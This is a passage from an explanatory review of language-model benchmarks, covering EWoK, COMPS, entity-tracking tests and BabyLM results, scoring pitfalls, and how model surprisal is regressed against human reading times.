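Dividing by P(x) and P(y) keeps word pairs from scoring high just because the words are common. But PMI ignores how the words are related. "Eat" and "fork" often appear together, for example, even though people don't eat forks. PMI agreed moderately well with people's plausibility ratings for frequent word pairs. Transformer models, which take the rest of the sentence into account, are more accurate but still have trouble with new or counterfactual situations.

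*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five pretrained models on 1,215 pairs of sentences about people and things acting on each other. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in giving "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny".

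The laptop sentence describes an impossible event, and a model can reject it by learning only that buyers are people. The nanny pair is harder because both characters are people and either could tutor the other, so the model must have learned something about nannies and boys in particular. Rejecting impossible events is therefore weak evidence of detailed world knowledge.

Kauf and colleagues also found that a sentence's score depended on its surface features as well as its plausibility. Scores were consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, but less consistent between sentences that described the same event with synonyms. Someone who knows what nannies do should find the event equally plausible in either wording.

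The plausibility of a single sentence also depends on its context. If the boy is a chess champion and the nanny wants to learn, "The boy tutored the nanny" is more likely than "The nanny tutored the boy."

### Two contexts and two targets

EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, supplies that missing context. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built each item from two contexts and two target sentences:

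- Context 1: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Context 2: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- Target 1: The piano is right of Ali.
- Target 2: The piano is left of Ali.

Target 1 fits context 1, and target 2 fits context 2. The scoring doesn't ask which target is more probable. It takes one target at a time and asks whether that target is more probable after its own context than after the other one. For the item to be fully right, both of these must hold:

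log P(target 1 | context 1) > log P(target 1 | context 2)

log P(target 2 | context 2) > log P(target 2 | context 1)

PMI helps to explain why this works. The log-probability of a target after a context equals the target's overall log-probability plus the PMI between the two:

log P(T | C) = log P(T) + PMI(C, T)

Each comparison has the same target on both sides, so log P(T) cancels, leaving only the difference in PMI. Even if people write "left of" ten times as often as "right of", this doesn't affect the comparison.

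The table gives invented log-probabilities for four models. Each "right" or "left" column heading stands for the whole target sentence.

| Invented model | "Right" after turning left | "Right" after turning right | "Left" after turning left | "Left" after turning right | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the context properly | −12.0 | −14.0 | −13.5 | −11.5 | 2 |
| Uses it, but always favours "left" | −15.0 | −16.0 | −11.0 | −10.0 | 2 |
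| Favours words already in the context | −14.0 | −12.0 | −11.0 | −13.0 | 0 |
| Favours any target after turning left | −12.0 | −13.0 | −11.0 | −12.0 | 1 |

The model in the second row gives "The piano is left of Ali" the higher probability whichever way Ali turns. A test that compared both targets after a single context would mark it wrong whenever Ali turned left. The model gets full credit on EWoK because "The piano is right of Ali" is still somewhat more probable after a left turn than after a right turn.

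The fourth row shows why there are two targets. One context may make any following sentence more probable, perhaps because the context's wording is more ordinary. With only one target, this effect would look like knowledge, but with two, the model gets one comparison right and the other wrong.

Many texts repeat words, but a model that relies on this pattern gets everything wrong in the third row, where "left" in the context calls for "right" in the target. Such items can push a model below chance, so an average near 50% might combine success on some items with systematic error on others.

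EWoK's criterion is lenient in that a model gets credit for responding to the context in the right direction, however small the response and whatever the model would write. The second model gets credit even though, if it had to continue the story after Ali turned left, it would be about 55 times as likely to write the wrong sentence as the right one.

Guessing would get both comparisons right a quarter of the time, so the 50% chance level that BabyLM uses for EWoK implies that it scores each comparison separately. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trains models on the language that individual children heard, may also use a different comparison. It describes its EWoK score as how often the model gives the correct continuation the higher probability. Taken literally, this means comparing the two targets after one context, so the overall frequency of each target would again affect the score.

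### What the items contain

The dataset, EWoK-core-1.0, has 4,374 items covering 192 concepts in 11 domains. Three domains are social (interactions, properties and relations), three are physical (interactions, dynamics and relations) and two concern materials (dynamics and properties). The other three are agent properties, quantities and spatial relations. The concepts are basic ones, such as "help" and "deceive" in social interactions and "left" and "right" in spatial relations.

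Each item starts as a template with slots for people, objects and places. The piano item's template might be "[object] is in front of [agent]. [agent] turns left." The slots can be restricted, so that an item about bouncing gets an object that bounces. A researcher can fill the slots with different names or objects to generate a new version of the dataset and see whether the scores change. But as with BLiMP, items made from the same template are not independent tests of a concept.

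The two contexts can differ in several ways, and so can the two targets. These examples are invented, apart from the ones about the piano:

| What differs | Type of contrast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Opposites | Ali turns left / right |
| Contexts | Negation | The vase is fragile / is not fragile |
| Contexts | Swapped fillers | Ali lent Sam a ladder / Sam lent Ali a ladder |
| Targets | Swapped concepts | The piano is left / right of Ali |
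| Targets | Swapped fillers | Sam owes Ali a favour / Ali owes Sam a favour |

The swapped contexts are the hardest to get right by word association. "Ali lent Sam a ladder" and "Sam lent Ali a ladder" contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give a target the same score after either.

Some contexts state the relevant fact directly and others only imply it. The piano item is indirect because the reader has to work out where things are relative to Ali after he turns.

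### Results for larger models

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them did worse than people. On items that most people would consider trivial, human accuracy was about 95%, while the best model, a 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon tuned to follow instructions, reached about 80%.

The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations, even though deceiving someone is more complicated than standing to the left of a piano. Fiction and conversation deal with helping and deceiving at length, but writers seldom say whether something is on the left or the right. Left and right also change with the viewer, so sentences that mention them are hard to learn from without seeing the scene.

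The gap between domains could also come partly from how the items are written, since domains differ in wording and types of contrast as well as in subject. Ivanova and colleagues checked whether sentence length, word frequency and similar features predicted the models' accuracy, and found that both these features and the domain had an effect.

They also ran a much simpler model, word2vec, which represents each word by a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. It scored 54.2%, so word association alone does only slightly better than guessing. This score replaced the 39% reported in the preprint, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024).

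Besides comparing probabilities, the team prompted the models either to rate how plausible a context and target were together or to choose the context that suited a target. For most models, comparing probabilities gave higher accuracy than prompting, as it usually does in tests of grammar. So misunderstood instructions can't explain the 15-point gap between people and the best model.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and published EWoK scores for the current leaders are hard to find. Stanford CRFM's platform *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* had scored commercial models on the test, but it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM's official leaderboards are not due to receive new evaluations.

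The published results therefore don't show whether the gap between models and people has closed. It probably has for the strongest models, which are far more capable than a 40-billion-parameter Falcon. But a prompted score from a commercial model wouldn't be directly comparable with the 80%, which came from comparing probabilities.

### Inherited properties

COMPS tests a narrower kind of knowledge, namely which properties belong to which things. In *COMPS* (2022), Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger attribute one property to two concepts, only one of which has it. They then test whether a model prefers the correct sentence. The set has three parts, shown here with an example of each:

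| Part | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. |
| New member of a category | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. |
| New member with a distractor | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a dax can fly. |

No model can have memorised anything about wugs, because the word is invented. To get the second part right, the model has to apply the property of robins to wugs. But it could also succeed by associating flying with the nearby word "robin". The distractor removes that shortcut because both sentences now mention robins and penguins, so the model has to track which name goes with which bird.

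A model can reject "A table can fly" by telling animals from furniture, so some pairs use a wrong concept closely related to the right one, such as a penguin in place of a robin.

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models and found that they easily told very different concepts apart but had more difficulty with related ones. In the simple version, many models seemed to pass properties on to new members, but adding the distractor lowered their accuracy, sometimes to below chance. Because the models had done well without the distractor, they evidently had the facts about robins but had trouble applying them to the right name. Scores below chance suggest a systematic preference, such as assigning the property to whichever creature came last.

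COMPS compares the probability of a property, such as "can fly", after two concepts, such as "robin" and "penguin", much as EWoK compares the probability of a target after two contexts. To cancel out word frequency, the software has to score only the property, given the words before it. If it scores the whole sentence, the result depends partly on whether "robin" or "penguin" is the more common word.

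### Why small models stay near 50%

EWoK was the hidden task for the text tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, and most entries scored close to chance on it. The highest score was 58.4%. Results under the current limit on passes are no better:

| Model | Words | BLiMP | EWoK | COMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100M | 86.1 | 58.4 | – |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10M | 81.2 | 54.6 | – |
| GPT-BERT baseline | 10M | 71.7 | 49.5 | – |
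| Looped GPT-BERT | 10M | 71.2 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama, 360M parameters | 10M | 69.6 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 10M | 65.2 | 50.6 | 51.8 |

The Llama results come from *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026), and the three baseline and looped models are on the leaderboard that *Looped GPT-BERT* reproduces. Among those three, GPT-2 is the worst on BLiMP by six points and the best on EWoK by about one. Its lead on EWoK is almost certainly due to chance, since a difference this small is within the sampling error of an EWoK score. Gülbahar and colleagues give EWoK less weight partly because of this noise, as they do the BLiMP Supplement. One failed training run beat properly trained models on both EWoK and COMPS.

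In 2024, many teams with masked models initially reported scores of 60 to 70% on EWoK. The organisers traced these scores to a fault, confined to EWoK, in how the software handled ties. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* explains that when two sequences had the same probability, the software chose the option with label 0. If that option was always correct, a model that tied on 20% of the items and guessed on the rest would score 60%, and one that tied on 40% would score 70%. Once the software broke ties at random, most of the models' scores fell to between 50 and 60%.

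A score near 50% has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest is vocabulary, since a model can't reason about pianos if it has never come across the word. The organisers tried to rule this out in 2024 by removing any item with a word that occurred fewer than twice in their training corpora. *Baby Scale* kept an item only if every token in it occurred at least once in the training text. These filters still leave in many words that a model has had little chance to learn, because seeing "fragile" once or twice teaches it very little about what happens to a dropped vase.

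The organisers suggest another possible cause, which is that the training text doesn't contain the facts. Much of the BabyLM corpus is conversation, and parents don't explain to a toddler that turning left puts the piano on the right, since the toddler can learn that by turning. The 2024 GPT-BERT results offer some support. The model had the best EWoK scores at both corpus sizes, and its makers had adjusted the corpus to include text better suited to the tests. But it also made far more passes over its text than the later models were allowed, so the adjusted corpus may not be the reason for its scores.

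The organisers also raise the possibility that current architectures learn linguistic patterns more easily than relationships between concepts. Nearly every English sentence contains an example of subject-verb agreement, while few sentences in 10 million words concern where a piano is relative to someone who has just turned. The same amount of text can therefore be enough to learn agreement but too little to learn such spatial relations.

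Finally, a model may have the relevant knowledge but make too little use of the context. In the piano item, the contexts differ by one word, which has to influence the sentence that follows. The distance is short, so a limited context window isn't the cause. Small models can also use earlier words for agreement, but agreement affects the form of a particular word. Here, a change in the situation has to alter the probability of a statement about it.

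COMPS could help separate missing facts from weak use of context, because some items, such as "A robin can fly", need no earlier sentence. If a small model did well on known concepts but failed on items with invented words such as "wug" and "dax", its problem would be using context. An overall COMPS score of 51 or 52% can't show this, since it may average above-chance results on the robin items with below-chance results on the items with distractors, so separate scores for each part would be more useful. For EWoK, the easiest check would be to compare direct contexts with indirect ones. If a model gives "The piano is left of Ali" the same probability whether or not the context has just stated it, the model has a more basic problem than not knowing how turning works.

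## Entity tracking and the effect of answer format

Entity tracking means keeping up with the state of things as it changes over the course of a text. In the piano item, the situation changes once, when Ali turns, but in most texts it keeps changing. Some of these changes are unstated. After following a recipe's instructions to put eggs in a bowl and mix them, a cook knows that the eggs are no longer whole, even though the recipe doesn't mention it.

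Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the standard test, which is about objects in boxes. In a small version with three boxes and two moves, the model reads that Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 the apple and Box 3 the bell. The text then moves the book from Box 1 to Box 2, and the apple from Box 2 to Box 3:

| | At the start | After the first move | After the second move |
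|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | book | nothing | nothing |
| Box 2 | apple | apple, book | book |
| Box 3 | bell | bell | bell, apple |

The model completes a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". Its answer is right only if it names everything in the box and nothing else. The full test has seven boxes that hold up to three objects each, and twelve operations that move objects, add new ones or take them out. The model completes the sentence for every box at the start and again after each operation.

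### Ruling out copying and guessing

After the first move, Box 3 still contains only the bell, so a model can answer correctly by copying the opening description. Such cases are common because one operation changes at most two of the seven boxes.

Trivial cases had already inflated the results of an earlier study. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's hidden states, and it was correct in about 75% of cases. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of all the cases were trivial, because the beaker either had the same contents as at the start or was empty, which is obvious from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8% on the trivial cases and 3.1% on the rest.

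They therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the box. In the example, two operations have affected Box 2 by the end, and one has affected each of the others. They also left out any operation that empties a box, and chose objects that could plausibly be in any of the boxes, so that patterns common in ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in bowls, wouldn't help.

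The prompt included two solved examples, which a model might imitate by filling in the slots. To check for this, one version used examples with different objects and wording from the test, including "containers" instead of "boxes". Another version added the instruction to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, so the model had to track what was inside. For comparison, a program guessed up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box, a much harder baseline to beat than guessing from all the objects in the story.

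### The first results and the role of code

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening description. Of the four models in the main comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guessing program. The GPT-3.5 model was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations had affected a box. It did fairly well with the reworded examples, but in the version with unnamed contents, its accuracy fell close to the guessing program's after several operations.

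The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this explained their better entity tracking, since programmers have to keep track of the values of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing models with versions of them trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model at 7 billion, but it did little for the smallest Llama 2. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, scored 64.9% on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

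In their results, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 97.9% on unaffected boxes and 4.3% on the others, so it was hardly tracking at all. Without the split, its overall score of 28.7% could be mistaken for weak tracking.

### Stories about tidying a room

These scores are old and partly reflect how hard the box task is to follow. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) instead used short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things such as keys and letters between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. The model compares two continuations, and only one of them takes the object from where it now is.

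People chose correctly 79.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 89.0% on the simplest stories to 76.0% on the hardest ones they saw. In the Pythia family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, scored near 100% at every level of difficulty. Much stronger models have come out since, so tracking a few objects in a short story is probably no longer a challenge for large models.

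The result for the 410-million-parameter model is less secure. In the published examples of the two simplest levels, the correct continuation mentions more places that have already appeared in the story, so a model that favours repeated words would choose correctly. After a photo goes into a bag, for instance, the correct continuation has it taken out of the bag, while the wrong one has it taken out of a drawer the story hasn't mentioned. Drożdż and Heilbron showed that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the objects' names with made-up words, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the places stayed the same. The difference in repeated places largely disappears in the examples of harder stories, so the near-perfect scores there are better evidence of tracking.

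In the comparison behind "exceeds human performance", people had at most 40 seconds to read a story before the question, while a transformer can look back at every word. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and report that they had no trouble with their own box task when they could reread it.

The answer format also had a large effect on accuracy, as it does in tests of grammar. Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of Ai2's OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 points when they had to write the location themselves. It didn't raise accuracy when the test compared probabilities instead, and it lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.0%. Small changes to the question can matter as well. The GPT models that Kim and Schuster tested did worse when asked about one box than when asked to list all of them.

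### How models find the answer

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running list of each box's contents in the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. They trained probes on the model's hidden state at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The probes detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). Other probes, trained to identify which of the seven boxes an object was in, stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%).

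The model seems to collect the relevant facts only when it reaches the question. It also doesn't appear to apply the operations one by one across its layers, since in earlier layers the box's earlier contents were no easier to read than its final contents.

When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model also marks the jar as removed everywhere, not just from Box 2. This works in Kim and Schuster's stories because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail when there was more than one of the same object, and wrote new stories to check. When two boxes each held a pill and one pill was removed, Code Llama left out the other pill 56% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so 27% of the time. Erasing the mark from the hidden states brought the missing pill back in almost three-quarters of these failures, so the mark was causing most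 of them.

A model can therefore do well on the original test, even after several operations, without tracking which box an object was removed from.

### From writing an answer to choosing one

BabyLM added an entity-tracking task in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues replaced the written answer with a choice among five continuations, compared by the probability the model assigns to each, so that the task could be used to test small models.

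One continuation is correct. The organisers made the four wrong ones, or distractors, by copying the box's earlier contents, the contents of a neighbouring box or the result of the latest action, and by randomly swapping, adding or removing objects. For Box 3 in the example, the options might be:

| Continuation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| the bell and the apple | Correct answer |
| the bell | Earlier contents of Box 3 |
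| the book | Contents of Box 2 |
| the apple | Latest move |
| the bell and the book | Random swap |

Random guessing scores 20%, but a model that consistently chooses one kind of answer can score below that on boxes whose contents have changed. If it always repeats the opening description, it picks "the bell" here and gets the item wrong. It will get unaffected boxes right but miss most of the others, because the distractors include the answer from the opening description. If it chooses whatever was moved last, it picks "the apple".

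Every extra word also lowers a continuation's score. For a causal model, "the bell and the apple" can never be more probable than "the bell", because the longer phrase begins with the shorter one. The order can reverse only if the software scores a full stop at the end. A preference for short answers hurts the model on Box 3 but helps on Box 2, where the correct answer is just "the book".

Unlike the two sentences of a BLiMP pair, the five continuations aren't matched for length or wording.

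### High and low scores without tracking

Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, compared an ordinary transformer with BLaLM, a model that replaces the transformer's attention with a running memory. The ranges cover three learning rates:

| Model | Training words | BLiMP | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10M | 64.5–65.4 | 14.5–18.1 |
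| BLaLM | 10M | 63.1–66.9 | 28.7–40.9 |
| Transformer | 100M | 72.4–72.8 | 18.2–20.6 |
| BLaLM | 100M | 73.4–74.6 | 14.7–22.0 |

BLaLM's lead in keeping track of boxes disappeared when it trained on ten times as many words, even though its grammar improved. Its running memory seems well suited to the task, but more text seems unlikely to destroy a real ability to track objects. The extra training probably changed which kind of continuation the model rates as most probable. The spread between runs supports this explanation, since three BLaLM runs with the same settings scored 13%, 33% and 15%.

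The difference matters for the paper's conclusion that linear attention helps small models learn from limited text. At 10 million words, the best BLaLM averaged 36.0 over six measures and the best transformer 32.3. Without entity tracking, the BLaLM averages 35.0 and the transformer 35.1.

The tokenizer can also affect the score. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, enlarging the vocabulary from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens raised a standard masked model's score from 32.6% to 42.9% on one corpus but lowered it from 31.2% to 27.5% on another. A larger vocabulary splits fewer words, which changes how many tokens each continuation has. This may partly explain the changes, but not why the effect depended on the corpus.

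Misjudging the chance level can also lead to misread scores. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports scores that swung between 20% and 40% during training, and interprets them as showing that the model actively disfavoured the correct continuations. That would follow if there were two options, but there are five, so the scores are at or above the nominal chance level of 20%.

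### The U-shaped curves

In the 2025 challenge, Charpentier and colleagues found that entity tracking scores tended to start high, drop and then rise again. This pattern was clearer among models trained on 100 million words than among those trained on 10 million. One would instead expect a model's score to start near 20% and rise as it learns.

The high initial score can't come from tracking, because the model has hardly learned any English by then. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) finds that masked models score about 42% before any training and attributes the high initial score to the length and frequency of the answers. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its choice depends largely on the number of tokens in each answer. As the model learns which words are common and which phrases recur, it develops other preferences that happen to score lower on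 the test.

The later rise is harder to interpret. It could be the beginning of real tracking. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for U-shaped results in larger models, in which a model first learns an easier task that leads to wrong answers and only later learns the intended one. Here the easier task might be copying the opening description. But the rise could also be another change of preference.

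Bylinina's own experiment shows how easily such a curve can mislead. She gave some of her models starting word vectors derived from pictures, and early in training some of these models scored 17 points higher on entity tracking than the model without pictures. Both kinds of model were losing the high score they had started with, but the ones with pictures lost it about a thousand training steps later. The gap came from this delay, so it doesn't show that seeing objects helps a model keep track of them.

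### What a breakdown would show

Bylinina found the mistake partly by splitting the scores by number of operations, which revealed a pattern that isn't visible in the overall score. At every checkpoint, her models did worst on boxes that no operation had affected and best on boxes that five had affected. A model that tracks the boxes' contents should show the opposite pattern.

The kind of wrong answer a model chooses would be just as useful:

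| How the model chooses | Unaffected boxes | Affected boxes | Typical wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, with slips | High | Declines with more operations | No single type |
| Copies the opening description | High | Very low | Earlier contents |
| Follows the latest action | Low | Right only when that action settles the answer | Result of the latest action |
| Prefers short answers | Depends on answer length | Depends on answer length | Shortest option |

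If the model often selected the neighbouring box's contents, that would suggest it retains the objects but not where they belong. The organisers would also have to report which distractors each item contains, because the items can't all use the same types. For an unaffected box, the earlier contents are the correct answer, so they can't be a distractor.

EWoK's design could remove the preferences themselves. The test could score "Box 3 contains the bell and the apple" after the original story and after a version where the apple goes to Box 1. The two stories differ only in a box number, so a model that ignores where the apple went would have no basis for scoring the sentence higher after the original.

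## How surprisal is compared with human reading times

The tests so far score a model's choice as right or wrong. Reading times have no correct answer, so researchers instead check whether people slow down on the words that have high surprisal under the model.

### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001 and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. The theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal given the words before it. Surprisal should be calculated from the reader's own probabilities, but nobody can observe those, so researchers use a model's instead. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that Hale used a grammar whose rules had probabilities. Most researchers now use pretrained language models.

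Levy gave a reason to expect a link between surprisal and reading times. Suppose a reader halfway through a sentence considers eight equally likely continuations. The next word fits only two of them, so its probability was one quarter. Each of those two now has a probability of one half, four times what it was before. Levy measured the size of this revision by relative entropy, which compares two probability distributions, and showed that it always equals the word's surprisal, which here is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

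In the usual form of the theory, the relation is also linear, so each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, "barks" after "The dogs" would take about 18 milliseconds longer to read than "bark", since their surprisals were 11.0 and 6.6 bits. Under a linear relation, the predicted time added by the surprisal of "marmalade" is the same whether the reader takes the word in whole or in two pieces, because the surprisals of the pieces add up to that of the whole word.

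In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Levy found a nearly linear relation between surprisal and reading time in both eye-tracking and self-paced reading, across about six orders of magnitude of probability. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues later extended the finding to 11 languages, and Cory Shain and colleagues supported it in 2024 with a larger collection of English data.

Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg argued in 2021 that reading time follows a word's probability, not the logarithm of that probability. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) describes their materials as 216 sets of three sentences that made the same word highly, moderately or only slightly predictable. For example, "glasses" is highly predictable in "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class". On their account, a fall in probability from 80% to 40% slows readers a great deal and a fall from 1% to 0.5% hardly at all. The logarithmic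 account predicts the same slowdown for both.

Brothers and Kuperberg measured predictability by cloze probability, the share of people who supply a given word when asked to continue a sentence. A cloze test with a hundred people can't distinguish a word with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million, and the two accounts differ most in that range. For ordinary text, where many words are improbable, the evidence for a logarithmic relationship is stronger.

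Other dissenters think the curve bends the opposite way, with each additional bit of surprisal adding more reading time than the last. Jacob Hoover and colleagues reported this for English in 2023. In the same year, Weijie Xu and colleagues found signs of it in some of the seven languages they tested, but the result depended heavily on which language model supplied the surprisals. A nearly linear relation is therefore a reasonable working assumption, and most of the analyses below assume one. If the true relation is curved, a model can score slightly higher or lower because its surprisals happen to fit a straight line better or worse.

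### Measuring how long people read

In self-paced reading, a person sees one word at a time and presses a button to see the next. The time between presses is the reading time. This data is easy to collect, but people often press the button before they have finished processing a word, so the delay shows up on the next word, an effect called spillover.

The Maze task makes it harder for readers to move on before they have processed a word. At each step, the reader chooses which of two words continues the sentence, and researchers measure how long the choice takes. In a version called A-Maze, a program selects the wrong words.

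Eye-tracking lets people read a normal page and go back when they want to. It gives several measures for each word. Suppose a reader looks at "postman" for 210 milliseconds, shifts to another letter of the word for 90, moves on, and later returns to it for 150:

| Measure | What it counts | "postman" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first look only | 210 ms |
| Gaze duration | All looks before the eyes first leave the word | 300 ms |
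| Total time | All looks, including later returns | 450 ms |

Psycholinguists usually think that the first fixation on a word reflects recognising it, and that longer measures also reflect fitting it into the sentence. "Reading time" can therefore cover different amounts of processing, and a model may predict one measure better than another.

Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, give the sizes of several English collections. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) gives those of the older Dundee corpus, and *Clozing the Gap* describes the UCL sentences, which BabyLM uses:

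| Collection | Text | Method | Readers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 13 passages | Self-paced | 35 | 7,234 words |
| Natural Stories | 10 stories | Self-paced | 181 | 10,256 words |
| Natural Stories | The same stories | A-Maze | 95 | 10,256 words |
| Dundee | 20 news articles | Eye-tracking | 10 | 51,500 words |
| Provo | 55 short paragraphs | Eye-tracking | 84 | 2,745 words |
| OneStop, ordinary reading | News articles | Eye-tracking | 180 | 35,181 words |
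| UCL | Separate sentences | Self-paced | 117 | 361 sentences |
| UCL | A subset of these | Eye-tracking | 43 | 205 sentences |

MECO is a multilingual corpus of eye movements recorded as people read short encyclopedia-style texts in their own language. Its first release covered 13 languages. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) analyses the Spanish data from MECO's second wave, which contain 46,442 observations from 45 readers.

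In 2024, Andrea de Varda, Marco Marelli and Simona Amenta added cloze probabilities and predictability ratings to the 205 UCL sentences. BabyLM takes its reading data from the resulting dataset.

### From surprisal to a regression

Surprising words are often long and rare, and people read long, rare words slowly in any context. A simple correlation between surprisal and reading time gives the model credit for all of that. The standard analysis therefore asks what surprisal adds once the researcher has accounted for the word itself. It goes like this:

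1. Line up the model's output with the words people read, adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens. Drop unsuitable data. Kajikawa and colleagues remove the first and last word of each sentence, words with punctuation attached, words the eyes skipped, and self-paced times under 100 or over 3,000 milliseconds.
2. Choose the baseline predictors, which are the variables that could explain reading time without any help from context. Length and frequency are nearly universal, and many studies add the word's position.
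3. Allow for spillover by including the same variables for the previous word or two.
4. Fit one regression with the baseline predictors alone and another that also has surprisal. A regression predicts reading time as a weighted sum of its predictors and picks the weights that fit best.
5. Compare how well the two predict reading times, preferably ones that played no part in setting the weights.

With one word of spillover, the second regression looks like this, where t is the current word and t−1 the one before:

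time(t) = b₀ + b₁ length(t) + b₂ length(t−1) + b₃ frequency(t) + b₄ frequency(t−1) + b₅ surprisal(t) + b₆ surprisal(t−1) + error

The first regression leaves out the two surprisal terms. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) uses nearly the same pair of regressions for Chinese. Kajikawa and colleagues include the previous two words instead of only the previous one.

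The fifth step needs unseen data because adding predictors never makes a least-squares regression fit its own data worse, and even a column of random numbers improves the fit a little. Kajikawa and colleagues divide the words into ten parts, set the weights on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. With this method, a useless predictor can score below zero.

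The choice of baseline predictors affects the result considerably. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) includes the reading time of the previous word, which accounts for stretches where a reader was slow for unrelated reasons but may also absorb some of the delay caused by the previous word's surprisal. *Human-like fleeting memory* also tests a stricter baseline that replaces length and frequency with a separate starting value for every distinct word. This baseline covers everything constant about a word, so surprisal can help only by explaining why the same word takes longer to read in one place than another.

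### Two ways to score the gain

The first score is the gain in variance explained, or ΔR². R² compares a regression's squared errors with those of a guesser who always predicts the average time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the regression) / (squared errors of the guesser)

ΔR² is the regression's R² with surprisal minus its R² without it. Suppose always guessing the mean reading time gives squared errors that total 100,000, the baseline regression reduces the total to 80,000, and adding surprisal reduces it to 76,000. R² rises from 20% to 24%, so ΔR² is 4 percentage points.

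The second is the gain in log-likelihood. The regression puts a bell curve around each predicted reading time, and the actual time gets a high probability if it falls near the middle of that curve. The gain is the average increase in the logarithm of this probability when surprisal is added to the regression.

The two are closely related. Let q be the share of the variance left over by the baseline that surprisal goes on to explain:

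q = ΔR² / (1 − R² of the baseline)

If researchers fit and score an ordinary regression on the same data, the log-likelihood gain per word is −½ ln(1 − q). In the example, q is 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%, and the gain is about 0.026 nats per word. Here is that case beside two others with a stronger baseline:

| R² of the baseline | R² with surprisal | ΔR² | q | Log-likelihood gain per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
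| 20% | 24% | 4 points | 5% | 0.026 |
| 60% | 64% | 4 points | 10% | 0.053 |
| 60% | 62% | 2 points | 5% | 0.026 |

The first two rows have the same ΔR², but the second has twice the gain in log-likelihood. The first and third have the same gain in log-likelihood, but the first has twice the ΔR². So the two scores can differ on whether a model predicts gaze duration better than first fixation, or English better than Spanish, because the baseline explains a different amount in each case. They always rank two models the same way when both are tested on the same data with the same baseline, as long as the regression is scored on the data it was fitted to.

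Even that guarantee doesn't hold on held-out data, because log-likelihood also depends on the width of the bell curves, which R² doesn't use. If the curves are narrow, a few very long reading times greatly lower the regression's log-likelihood.

Some papers report the total gain in log-likelihood and others the average. *Beyond Static and Linear* sums the gain over all words, while Kajikawa and colleagues divide it by the number of data points. A gain of 0.026 per word adds up to 26 over a thousand words and 260 over ten thousand, so totals from corpora of different sizes aren't comparable.

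### Averaging over readers, and the noise ceiling

A single reading time is mostly noise, because readers blink, get bored or think about other things. Averaging many people's times for the same word cancels out much of this noise, which raises R² even though the model is no better.

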